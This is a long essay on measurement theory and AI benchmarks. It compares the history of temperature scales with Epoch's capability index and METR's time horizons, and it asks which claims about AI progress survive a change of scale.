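If enough models and tasks passed the tests, realists could answer the claim that equal steps are always stipulated, because the results would support a particular spacing whatever curve people preferred. But Michell shows that the Rasch model can use ratios of abilities instead of differences and make identical predictions. A difference of one unit on one scale becomes a ratio of about 2.7 on the other, so passing every test would not settle whether the better model is one unit more capable or 2.7 times as capable.

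Epoch's index would fail single cancellation, which requires benchmarks to have the same order of difficulty for every model. By the index's equation, a model at 140 should do better on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should do better on ARC-AGI. The order changes because the benchmarks have different slopes. Additive conjoint measurement therefore can't support the index's equal steps, at least while the index includes benchmarks with different slopes.

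A good statistical fit does not show that an ability is a quantity either. Test designers often discard questions that fit badly. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), Michell describes attitude statements that he had given only an ordinal structure, yet people's responses fitted an item response model almost perfectly. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) agrees that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically achieve conjoint measurement, but holds that it could in principle.

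Borsboom thinks full conjoint measurement requires too much. An experimenter would have to change a person's ability or attitude by a chosen amount, for instance just enough to raise the probability of a favourable answer about the United Nations from 0.90 to 0.92. This is "very far removed from fitting a Rasch model". He also thinks using it as the test confuses the evidence that something is a quantity with the definition of a quantity. People can lay rods end to end because length is a quantity, and length would still be a quantity if they couldn't.

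AI developers have more control than psychologists, since they can run a model at different effort settings or test copies saved during training. But they do not know how to change one capability by a chosen amount without changing anything else.

### When perfect tests give only an order

Suppose a test had no random error, so every model passed all the tasks within its ability and failed the rest. A model that passed four tasks out of five would have an ability between the difficulties of the two hardest tasks. The five difficulties could be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 1, 2, 3, 40 and 500, and the results would be the same. Psychologists call this a Guttman scale, and it gives only an order. Distances can be estimated only if the test has some random error, because the success rate then depends on how far the model's ability is from the task's difficulty. On the Rasch scale, a success rate of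 73% would put the model one unit above the task, and 88% would put it two units above.

This puzzle is called the Rasch paradox. Michell compares it to seeing planets around a star through a haze and losing sight of them when the haze clears. An astronomer would suspect that the planets were an illusion created by the haze.

The distances on a Rasch scale depend on how the random errors are distributed. On the Rasch curve, the step from 88% to 98% is about 1.9 times as large as the step from 73% to 88%. If the errors followed a normal distribution instead, it would be about 1.6 times as large. Michell complains that psychometricians get the measurements they most want from what they know least about, the errors. The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma denied that this was a real paradox, and Michell's *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* (2014) defended the claim that it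 is.

Measuring the demands of a task separately avoids the paradox, because less noise would then make the measurement better. If every glass broke at one exact force, a breaking test would have no random error and would still give results in newtons. Similarly, a model that always succeeded on problems of up to 12 steps and always failed on longer ones would have a limit of exactly 12 steps.

But counting steps does not show that going from 5 steps to 10 is the same improvement in arithmetic as going from 10 to 15. Lewis raised the same difficulty about hours. Michell wants a theory that explains why one task takes, say, twice as much ability as another, and says psychologists have no such theory.

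### Measuring a capability before finding its mechanism

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that realists can meet even Borsboom's first condition for language models. Human reasoning plausibly depends on biological and cognitive mechanisms, but it is less clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave like people who reason.

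Researchers who study how models work internally could help by finding the parts responsible for a capability. According to Freiesleben, they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Realism about a model's "reasoning" would need a reliable link between internal structures and a much wider range of behaviour.

Voudouris and colleagues reply that measuring a disposition does not require knowing its mechanism. An evaluator can find the level of difficulty at which a model starts to fail without knowing what goes wrong inside it. Similarly, people made progress with thermometers while they still had false theories of heat. A realist needs evidence that the task's demands cause the failures, but controlled experiments can provide it without examining the model's internals.

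This reply is convincing for multi-step arithmetic but less so for reasoning, which is supposed to explain success on many kinds of task. Something in a model causes its answers, but separate response curves for logic puzzles, planning and legal problems would not show that the same thing causes its answers to all three. Evidence that the results share a common factor would help, though it would not identify the cause.

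A realist could retreat to saying that a capability is just the pattern of behaviour. Freiesleben objects that this gives up the causal account, because success on one set of tasks does not cause success on another. A strict realist could instead conclude that benchmarks measure no capabilities and stop using the word "capability" for language models. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, since talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do, and prefers to define a capability by its relations to other capabilities and to test results.

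## The position that theory and evidence together fix what is measured

Freiesleben's proposal belongs to a third position, between conventionalism and realism. It holds that people start from a convention because they have to start somewhere, and that later theory and evidence give them reasons to keep, correct or drop it. Tal calls such views coherentist because they justify a measurement by how well instruments, theories and statistical models fit together. Their main example is temperature. Mach used the same example to argue that people stipulate which steps in temperature are equal.

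### Fixed points that were not quite fixed

In 1693, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every thermometer maker used a private standard. Makers needed fixed points, meaning phenomena that always happen at the same temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang traced the search for them in a 2004 book. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's course notes on the book, lists early candidates, including the greatest heat of summer, melting butter and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Isaac Newton used melting snow and the heat of blood.

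Thermometers got their numbers from fixed points, so nobody could use a numbered thermometer to check whether a proposed fixed point always occurred at the same temperature. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, then built thermoscopes, which have a fluid that rises as it warms but no numerical scale. If the fluid stood at the same height whenever ice melted, that was evidence that melting ice was a fixed point.

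People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with the senses, and then used them to correct the senses. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, but a thermoscope gives one reading. Chang uses the term "epistemic iteration" for this process, in which each new standard starts from an older one and then corrects it.

The boiling temperature of water turned out to be less fixed than it seemed. In the 1770s, Jean-André De Luc found that water warmed by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a vigorous boil. He suspected that dissolved air was affecting the boiling, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. The purified water boiled at 112.2 °C. In 1812, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac measured a boiling point of 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and 100.0 °C in a metal one.

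A committee of the Royal Society of London recommended a standard air pressure, and Henry Cavendish advised putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. François Marcet later confirmed that steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100 °C even when the water was above 105 °C. Around 1880, John Aitken found that steam in dust-free air can cool below its usual condensing temperature without condensing. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air contains dust, which nobody had thought to filter out.

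Experimenters still had to choose which phenomenon to use as a fixed point on the temperature scale and which number to give it. But they had to test whether the phenomenon happened at a constant temperature, and discover the conditions under which it did. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) attributes this constancy to disciplined handling of messy materials.

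### Regnault's test

Mach pointed out that two fixed points on a thermometer do not settle how the degrees between them should be spaced. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 °C, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, because the choice of thermometer depends on a law of expansion that nobody can test directly without already knowing the temperature.

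De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he thought should give a temperature exactly halfway between them. On a scale with boiling at 80, the halfway point is 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6 and the alcohol one 33.7, so De Luc favoured mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, and John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption.

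In work published in 1847, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers using hardly any theory of heat, by checking whether those of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers did not agree. According to the NYU notes, when his air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0 °C and one made of crystal read 360.5 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 °C.

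The test assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time. Mapping Ignorance calls agreement between instruments a minimum condition for treating something as measurable. Mach considered the better agreement of gas thermometers a convenience, but people had to discover that mercury thermometers disagreed with each other. Anyone who chose mercury as the standard would also have had to choose a type of glass, and that choice would have changed the temperature of a furnace by several degrees.

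Regnault's test could not show that air expands evenly, since all air thermometers could agree and still share the same distortion. The test could also have been inconclusive, if two types of thermometer had each passed but disagreed with each other. Even gas thermometers disagree somewhat, and one filled with sulfuric acid gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320 °C.

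### Kelvin's two scales

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. He based it on Sadi Carnot's theory of an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat at a high temperature, does work and gives out heat at a low temperature. Carnot had shown that the efficiency of a reversible engine depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance it uses.

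In 1848, Thomson proposed that a unit of heat falling through any one degree should do the same amount of work. James Joule's research then convinced him that engines convert heat into work, which Carnot's theory did not allow. In 1854 he proposed a different definition:

*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂

Here *Q*₁ is the heat the engine takes in at temperature *T*₁, and *Q*₂ is the heat it gives out at *T*₂.

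The 1848 and 1854 scales can both have 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, but they space other temperatures differently. By the figures in the NYU notes, an air-thermometer reading of 200 °C is about 180 on the 1848 scale and within 0.2 of 200 on the 1854 scale. On the 1854 scale, the work an engine gets from a small temperature difference d*T* is proportional to d*T*/*T*. Each degree on the 1848 scale represents the same amount of work, so it corresponds to the same percentage change in *T*. The 1848 scale is therefore roughly the logarithm of the 1854 scale.

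Epoch's index and METR's time horizon are related in much the same way. Thermodynamics did not determine whether Thomson should define temperature by equal differences or equal ratios. He called the ratio definition more convenient, and it agreed closely with the air thermometers people already used.

Once he had chosen, experiments could show whether air expands evenly. Joule and Thomson forced gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would have kept the same temperature, but real gases cool slightly, and the amount of cooling shows how far they depart from the ideal. The air thermometer differed from the absolute scale by no more than about 0.4 degrees between 0 and 300 °C. Joule and Thomson had therefore shown by experiment that air expands almost evenly, which Regnault had to assume.

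The correction was circular, because it relied on readings from the thermometers it was supposed to correct. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this in 1887 by repeating the correction. They wrote the gas law as

*pv* = (1 − φ)*RT*

where *p* is pressure, *v* is volume, *R* is a constant and φ is a small correction that depends on temperature. A physicist can estimate φ from the uncorrected temperature, correct the thermometer and then estimate φ again. Near 300 °C, φ is about one part in 8,000. An initial error of 0.4 degrees changes it so little that the corrected temperature moves by about 0.0002 degrees.

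Chang thinks an abstract concept such as absolute temperature gets definite values only when someone successfully connects it to real instruments, so he does not think such corrections approach a value that already existed. A realist can accept the whole history and reply that the corrections converge because they are approaching a real temperature.

### Readings and results

Tal distinguishes two things that people call a measurement. An indication is the final state of an instrument, such as the height of a mercury column. An outcome is a claim about the object being measured, usually with a margin of error. People need a model of the measuring process to infer an outcome from an indication. For example, a surveyor who reads a length from a steel tape on a hot day has to allow for the expansion of the steel.

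The same indications can therefore lead to different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two tests of whether a model is good. The model's assumptions should fit what people know about the quantity from elsewhere; if they do, that is evidence that people are measuring the right quantity. Different instruments, environments and models should also give consistent outcomes, and if they do, that is evidence that the result reflects the object rather than the apparatus.

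In AI evaluation, a model's answers are indications, while its time horizon or its score on Epoch's index is an outcome. When METR corrected its curve-fitting mistake, the time horizons changed although the models' answers stayed the same.

### How a network defines reasoning

Psychologists had no theory comparable to thermodynamics from which to work out what their tests measured. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct (an abstract attribute such as reasoning) gets its meaning from its lawful relations to other constructs and to observable things. They called this web of relations a nomological network. If a test behaves as the network predicts, that is evidence that it measures the construct.

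Freiesleben argues that benchmarks for large language models need such networks, and uses reasoning as an example. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which puts narrow tasks at the bottom level, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. The reasoning tasks include continuing sequences, solving logical syllogisms and planning. The network also predicts that people who reason well tend to have good working memory, and that emotional intelligence is independent of reasoning.

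The next step is to build a benchmark for each task. A benchmark of sequence continuation might ask for the number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, which is 21. The questions should represent the task well and should not have been in the models' training data. Two separately built benchmarks of sequence continuation should give similar results. Anyone using the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms should also check that the scores predict how well models fill in those forms.

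The evaluator then combines the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, tests many models and compares the correlations with the network's predictions. Newer models tend to do better at most things, so positive correlations with working memory are easy to get, and the prediction about emotional intelligence is a harder test.

If the results contradict the network, the fault may lie in the benchmarks, the network, or both. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. Evaluators could revise the network instead, but that would change what they mean by "reasoning". Freiesleben has not carried out the procedure, so it is still unknown whether any existing set of benchmarks would pass.

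### Validity of a claim

The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane held that validity depends on how people interpret and use a score, and that the same score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this approach to GPQA, the set of difficult science questions that Artificial Analysis dropped from its index. They examine broader and broader claims, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced the benchmark:

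| Claim about a model with a high score | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Experts wrote the questions and do better on them than non-experts | A check that the questions cover each subject, and comparison with similar tests |
| It can answer graduate-level science questions in general | Human experts' scores provide a standard | Correlations with real graduate exams |
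| It can reason in general | The questions seem to require some reasoning | Evidence that separates reasoning from knowledge and memorisation |

A score can support a prediction even if nobody agrees on what it measures. If scores on olympiad mathematics reliably predict scores on linear algebra textbook problems, someone who needs a model for linear algebra can use the olympiad scores without deciding what mathematical reasoning is. The claim that a model has reached human-level reasoning requires much more evidence.

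Messick also cares about the consequences of using a score, as do Salaudeen and colleagues. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and so face extra obligations. A benchmark that measured something other than risk could give regulators a false sense of security.

Freiesleben objects that this makes validity too broad and says too little about what a word like "reasoning" means. The two approaches are closer than this objection suggests, because Kane also thought that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka adapt Kane's conditions to language models. Evaluators need a plausible theory of the capability and how it relates to other capabilities, and test data that represent the attributes the theory connects to that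 capability. Salaudeen and colleagues also think claims about constructs require such a network, and say that AI evaluation still lacks an explicit one.

Evaluators also need to say what kind of validity they have tested. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a test of how scores group together and a test of how well they predict other scores gave opposite results for the same economic benchmarks.

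### Starting from a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, ask evaluators to say in advance what a higher score should mean. They argue that every score already depends on some theory of capability. Average accuracy assumes that a model has a true score with random error around it. Item response theory assumes an underlying ability instead.

Other theories replace the single ability with several skills. To solve 3 + 4 − 1, for example, a test-taker needs both addition and subtraction. A cognitive diagnostic model estimates which skills each test-taker has, allowing for careless slips and lucky guesses. A Bayesian network also includes links between skills, so evidence about one skill changes the estimate of another. (Jo and Wilson discuss a fifth theory, based on response times, but a language model's delay often says more about its hardware than its ability.)

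Psychologists developed these theories for people, and the theories treat mistakes as random. A language model's mistakes often depend systematically on how someone words the question. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for wording:

observed score = true score + effect of wording + random error

A benchmark with only one wording of each question gives no way to separate the first two terms. Jo and Wilson used benchmarks with several versions of each question and assumed that the effects of wording average to zero over all natural versions. They tested seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks, including rhyming, formal fallacies and detecting sarcasm, and estimated capability under four of the theories.

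Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on the sarcasm task and a task about word categories, while item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate for sarcasm because the word-category questions were harder.

The two skill-based theories' estimates differed more for social reasoning. The models did badly at recommending films, and the cognitive diagnostic model could account for this only by lowering their social reasoning scores. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge as a skill and attributed more of the errors to it, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

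Jo and Wilson leave open which theory is correct and propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means, how the tasks are related, which sources of variation they allowed for, and whether other plausible theories give the same results.

A conventionalist could take the experiment as support, since the scores changed with the theory. But the theories also make testable predictions. If the models recommend films badly because they lack knowledge, giving them facts about the films should remove many of the errors. If it did not, the Bayesian network's explanation would lose support.

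### Objections to the comparison with temperature

Measures can agree with one another and still be wrong. Birge's six methods for finding the Planck constant agreed, but a shared error made them all wrong. AI benchmarks could also share a flaw, such as a type of question that developers train their models to answer. Borsboom argues that even large correlations are not enough to show that a test is valid.

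Freiesleben accepts that coherence does not prove that a capability causes the scores, but argues that a real cause would produce systematic correlations, so a correct network has to match them. Even if there is no common cause, matching correlations still partly justify describing models in the language of human psychology. This is weaker than what a realist wants, because without a common cause there is less reason to expect the same pattern in a new kind of model.

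Physicists reduced the risk of shared errors by comparing instruments that work in different ways. In 1837, Claude Pouillet used a thermocouple, which measures temperature through an electric current in two joined metals. According to the NYU notes, the thermocouple agreed with an air thermometer and put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. A similar check on AI benchmarks would need evidence other than question-and-answer tests, such as how models perform in real work.

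Networks from human psychology may also fit AI models badly. Because readers understand words like "reasoning" in their human sense, Freiesleben recommends starting with these networks and revising them if necessary. But revising a network changes the meaning of the word, and readers may not notice. Someone who hears that a model reasons well may expect it to have a good working memory too, as a person probably would.

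Borsboom doubts that networks can identify constructs even in psychology, because few theoretical terms there have a unique place in a network. Freiesleben attributes this problem to the practical difficulty of giving the same people many tests, which is much less of a problem with language models. But more tests would not help if a concept has no precise boundaries. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that poverty, for example, is too varied to put on a single scale without losing some of its meaning. General capability may be a concept of this kind.

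Lewis objected that AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water. Chang's history weakens the objection, because boiling water became a reliable fixed point only after people learned to control the pressure, the vessel and the position of the thermometer. Evaluators can similarly control a model's prompt, tools and effort setting.

But Epoch's two anchor models are more like the old platinum–iridium kilogram than boiling water. Anyone can boil water, whereas outsiders can test Claude 3.5 Sonnet only while Anthropic makes it available. Tasks are also imperfect anchors, because a task stops being a fair test once its answers get into training data.

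AI evaluation also lacks a theory as well supported as thermodynamics. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn pointed out that scientists can use a good theory to correct measurements. Dalton's law that elements combine in simple whole-number proportions initially conflicted with some of the best measurements, and chemists improved their methods by assuming that the law was right. Evaluators have no law of AI capability that they could trust over a benchmark in this way.

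## Which comparisons survive a change of scale

Until evaluators have such a law, they have to choose a scale partly by judgement, and two careful people can choose differently. This suggests that any claim about AI progress depends on convention if an equally defensible rescaling of the scores would overturn it. Perrier similarly asks for a measurement theory for AI that specifies which transformations preserve meaning.

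"GPT-5 is more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet" passes the test on Epoch's index, because every increasing function of the index keeps the two models in the same order. "GPT-5 is 15% more capable" fails, because moving the index's zero point can change the figure to 46%. Some claims about gaps also pass. The gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is always larger than the gap from GPT-4 to o3, since o3 lies between them. But whether the gap from GPT-4 to o3 is larger than the gap from o3 to GPT-5 depends on which increasing function is applied.

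The three positions disagree about which rescalings are defensible. A strong conventionalist thinks no fact could rule out a scale that keeps the right order, so most claims about the size of a gap will always depend on the choice of scale. A realist thinks this dependence shows only that nobody has found the right scale yet. A coherentist thinks theory and evidence can eliminate scales one by one, as they did for temperature, so a claim that depends on the choice of scale today may later hold on all the scales that remain.

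### Percentages, hours and averages

Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% on a test and another improves from 85% to 95%. Both gain ten percentage points, but Epoch's equation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The weaker model's odds rise from 1 to 1.5, which raises its log-odds by 0.41. The stronger model's odds rise from 5.67 to 19, which raises its log-odds by 1.21, about three times as much.

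Other scales give other answers:

| Scale | From 50% to 60% | From 85% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 10 |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 1.21 |
| Units on a normal curve | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Average attempts saved per success | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Added chance of ten successes in a row | 0.5 points | 40 points |

The last two rows assume that attempts are independent. Counting attempts makes sense for a user who can easily check answers and try again, and on that scale the weaker model improved more. Ten successes in a row matter when a single error ruins the work. Saying that one model's capability improved more relies on a convention, but a claim that names its scale, such as "users will need a third of an attempt less", does not.

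The relative size of two gains in time horizon depends on the scale. In minutes, the rise from 293 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6 is larger than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is only about 1.3 doublings, while getting from one minute to 293 took about eight. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.5 scores 150.0 and Opus 4.6 scores 155.0, a gain about a fifth as large as the one from GPT-4, at 126.2, to Opus 4.5.

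In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis points out that if horizons grow exponentially, doubling every six months, the latest seven months always add more minutes than all of previous history. Even if every horizon should be half as long because real work is messier than METR's tasks, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is still larger than everything before it. The success threshold does make a difference. On the 80% horizon, the same step is only about 40% as large as everything before it.

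Both scales have something in their favour. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so twice the hours might reasonably count as twice the progress. But a question from a doctoral mathematics exam could take an amateur weeks and a doctoral student far less time, and few people would say that the student's ability is greater by the same factor. Lewis allows that such intuitions could be wrong, because people may perceive large differences in ability as smaller than they are, much as they do with brightness and loudness.

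The horizon became about 2.5 times as long, whether measured in minutes, hours or weeks. That ratio describes task length, though, and has a wide margin of error. The lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5.

In both examples, every scale agrees about which model is better. A composite of several tests does not offer even that much. Suppose two models take two tests, and the first test has four options per question:

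| | First test | Second test | Plain average | Average after correcting the first test for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Model B | 80% | 51% | 65.5 | 62.2 |

Model A scores 90% on the first test and model B scores 80%, but B leads by 11 points on the second, so B has the higher plain average. Correcting the first test for a guessing rate of 25% changes its scores to 86.7% and 73.3%, which widens A's lead there from 10 points to 13.3. B's lead on the second test stays at 11, so A now has the higher average. Raising the first test's weight from 50% to 57% would have the same effect on the ranking.

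Corrections like this are routine. Epoch AI makes them for its index and also adjusts for faulty questions. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the questions in the three easier tiers were faulty, so Epoch treats 57% as the highest possible score, and a raw 40% becomes 70%. In a plain average, this rescaling would give the benchmark 1.75 times as much influence.

The way a designer divides up the questions matters too. Ho and colleagues concede that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would effectively double its weight in their fit, even with the same questions and answers. If someone split the first test in the example in half and each model scored the same on both halves, A would lead B by 73.3 to 70.3 on the plain average. The type of average also matters, since A leads on average log-odds but B leads on the geometric mean.

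A model that wins every test ranks first under any method in which a higher score on a test can only help. A model with 92% and 55%, for example, would beat both A and B. Leading models rarely win every test, but some rankings take a larger change in weights to reverse than others. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 68% to 64% on HLE-Diamond and lost by 61% to 72% on the hard part of CritPt. GPT-6 Astra leads on a plain average of the two, and Claude Opus 5.5 would lead only if HLE-Diamond had more than 73% of the weight. In the invented example, a 53% weight on the first test would be enough to reverse the ranking.

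### Sudden abilities and widening gaps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. Performance often seemed to jump at a certain size. This worried people concerned with safety because it suggested that a dangerous ability could appear without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 70% per digit it succeeds 17% of the time, and at 90%, 59% of the time. Two equal 20-point improvements per digit therefore raise the score by 14 points and then by 42.

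"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models because of how their answers are scored. On arithmetic problems, models in the GPT-3 family improved smoothly with size when each answer was scored by the number of edits needed to correct it. More than 92% of the sudden abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Harsh scoring also made image-recognition models seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

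Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. This is a fair point about usefulness. If only exact answers are useful, the models' usefulness did jump, even if nothing in the models changed abruptly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offered evidence that some jumps do not depend on the scoring rule. They compared models by their error in predicting text during training. On certain tasks, models stayed at the level of guessing until this error fell below a threshold, and then improved. This happened even under scoring rules that gave gradual credit. Rescaling the scores cannot remove such a threshold, because applying any function to a flat line leaves it flat.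 But it is hard to show that the line is flat. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that small models that seemed unable to do arithmetic scored above chance once the test was large enough.

In a later paper cited by Ho and colleagues, Schaeffer and others found that the choice of metric also partly determines how predictable a model's benchmark performance is from the computation used to train it.

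Economists had encountered the same problem with school test scores. Several studies found that the gap in scores between Black and white children in the United States widened in the first years of school. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, asked whether this finding depended on how the test scales were spaced. For example, if two hypothetical groups average 30 and 25 when they start school and 60 and 50 a few years later, the gap doubles from 5 points to 10. On a logarithmic scale the gap stays the same, because the higher average is 1.2 times the lower one both times. A scale that compressed high scores even more would show the gap narrowing.

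Bond and Lang applied order-preserving transformations to reading scores from two national surveys. Plausible transformations reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced that growth in the other. They concluded that scaling decisions probably accounted for all the growth up to first grade and some of the growth after that.

In a 2018 paper, Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score went on to complete. This gives the scale a unit, years of schooling, that means something outside the test. AI evaluators could similarly convert scores into money. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option, but what people will pay for an upgrade measures its value to them rather than how much capability it adds.

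School testing also offers a close parallel to Epoch's index. To track children's progress over many years, testers have to join easy tests for young children to harder ones for older children, a procedure called vertical scaling. According to Lewis, different methods of joining the tests can make progress seem to slow down or speed up, and there is little evidence to decide between them. Epoch has to join its benchmarks in a similar way, and most models have been tested on only a minority of them.

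### The curve behind Epoch's index

A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about as well as the S-shaped logistic curve that gives the index its spacing. The rises from 50% to 60% and from 85% to 95% are equal on the line, but on the curve the second is about three times the first. Ho and colleagues found that the line explained slightly more of the variation in scores, while the curve did slightly better on two other criteria, AIC and BIC. The two did about equally well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on data held back from the fit.

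Data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Chess ratings originally used a normal curve, and Lewis explains that chess organisations switched to the logistic one because weaker players were beating stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. With the spread that Arpad Elo assumed, a player 800 points behind should win about once in 430 games on the normal curve and about once in 100 on the logistic curve, and a large collection of games can show which is closer. The curves barely differ for evenly matched players, so only lopsided matches help distinguish them. The equivalent data for AI are benchmark scores near 0% and 100%, which are noisy.

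Lewis compared models' index scores with their ranks to show that using another curve would mostly change fine detail, such as whether the step from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.1 was bigger than the step from o3 to o3-pro. The correlation was about 0.97, so a graph of ranks looks much like a graph of the index.

Ranks would still be a poor way to measure the speed of progress, because they depend on how often companies release models. Lewis imagines a company that has a far better model ready. If it releases only that model, the top rank goes up by one, but if it releases a hundred intermediate versions on the way, the rank goes up by a hundred in the same period.

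The estimated speed of progress also stays fairly stable when the benchmarks change. Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The median estimate of the leading models' improvement was 0.54 units per year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that no small group of benchmarks produces the trend, but refitting cannot reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as their emphasis on mathematics and reasoning.

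OpenAI's main models are a harder case for the index. When Ho and colleagues included data from before 2023, an early version of GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was therefore about 1.6 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Ho and colleagues describe the later gap as possibly twice as large, and note that many people had the opposite impression.

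They suggest that people may have compared GPT-5 not with GPT-4 but with the notable models OpenAI released in between, such as GPT-4o and o3. Their other explanation is that the estimates for early models are unreliable, because few benchmarks cover them. Lewis thinks there is less to explain, because the curve determines the sizes of the gaps, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

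Other scales give very different ratios. By Lewis's estimate, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in minutes of time horizon is about 30 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The index's own equation can change which gap is larger. It predicts WinoGrande scores of 73% for GPT-3, 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. Before rounding, the gaps are 10.2 and 9.7 points, so GPT-4 was the slightly bigger advance. On a hard mathematics benchmark, GPT-5 would be the bigger advance by far.

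The claim that GPT-5 was the larger advance therefore does not survive a change of scale. A conventionalist has nothing further to ask, but a realist could say that either the scale or the public is wrong. People's impressions are some evidence here, because Epoch AI says that equal steps on the index should in theory be equally "impressive". But they are weak evidence about capability, because people also judge a release by its price, its speed and how long they waited for it.

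The published index now leaves out models from before 2023. This removes the least reliable estimates, but Lewis points out that it also removes the comparisons that people find most surprising. Few people have a firm opinion about whether the step from o3 to GPT-5 (2.9 points) was as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 (3.3 points).

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The most consequential dispute over spacing is about an apparent acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the scores of leading models. The bend came in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just below the factor of two they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method still found one 38% of the time on average.

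Epoch AI reported that growth on the published index sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40%, but Epoch AI dated that change to October 2024. It connected both changes with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the bend in the index. The method may explain the early date, because if two fitted lines have to meet at the bend, a sudden jump in scores can move the bend to before the jump.

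In a more careful analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, to four measures. It then checked how well each trend, fitted to earlier models, predicted later ones. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch built from mathematics questions. One line for reasoning models and another for the rest described all three best, with a sudden jump between the lines and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact rate.

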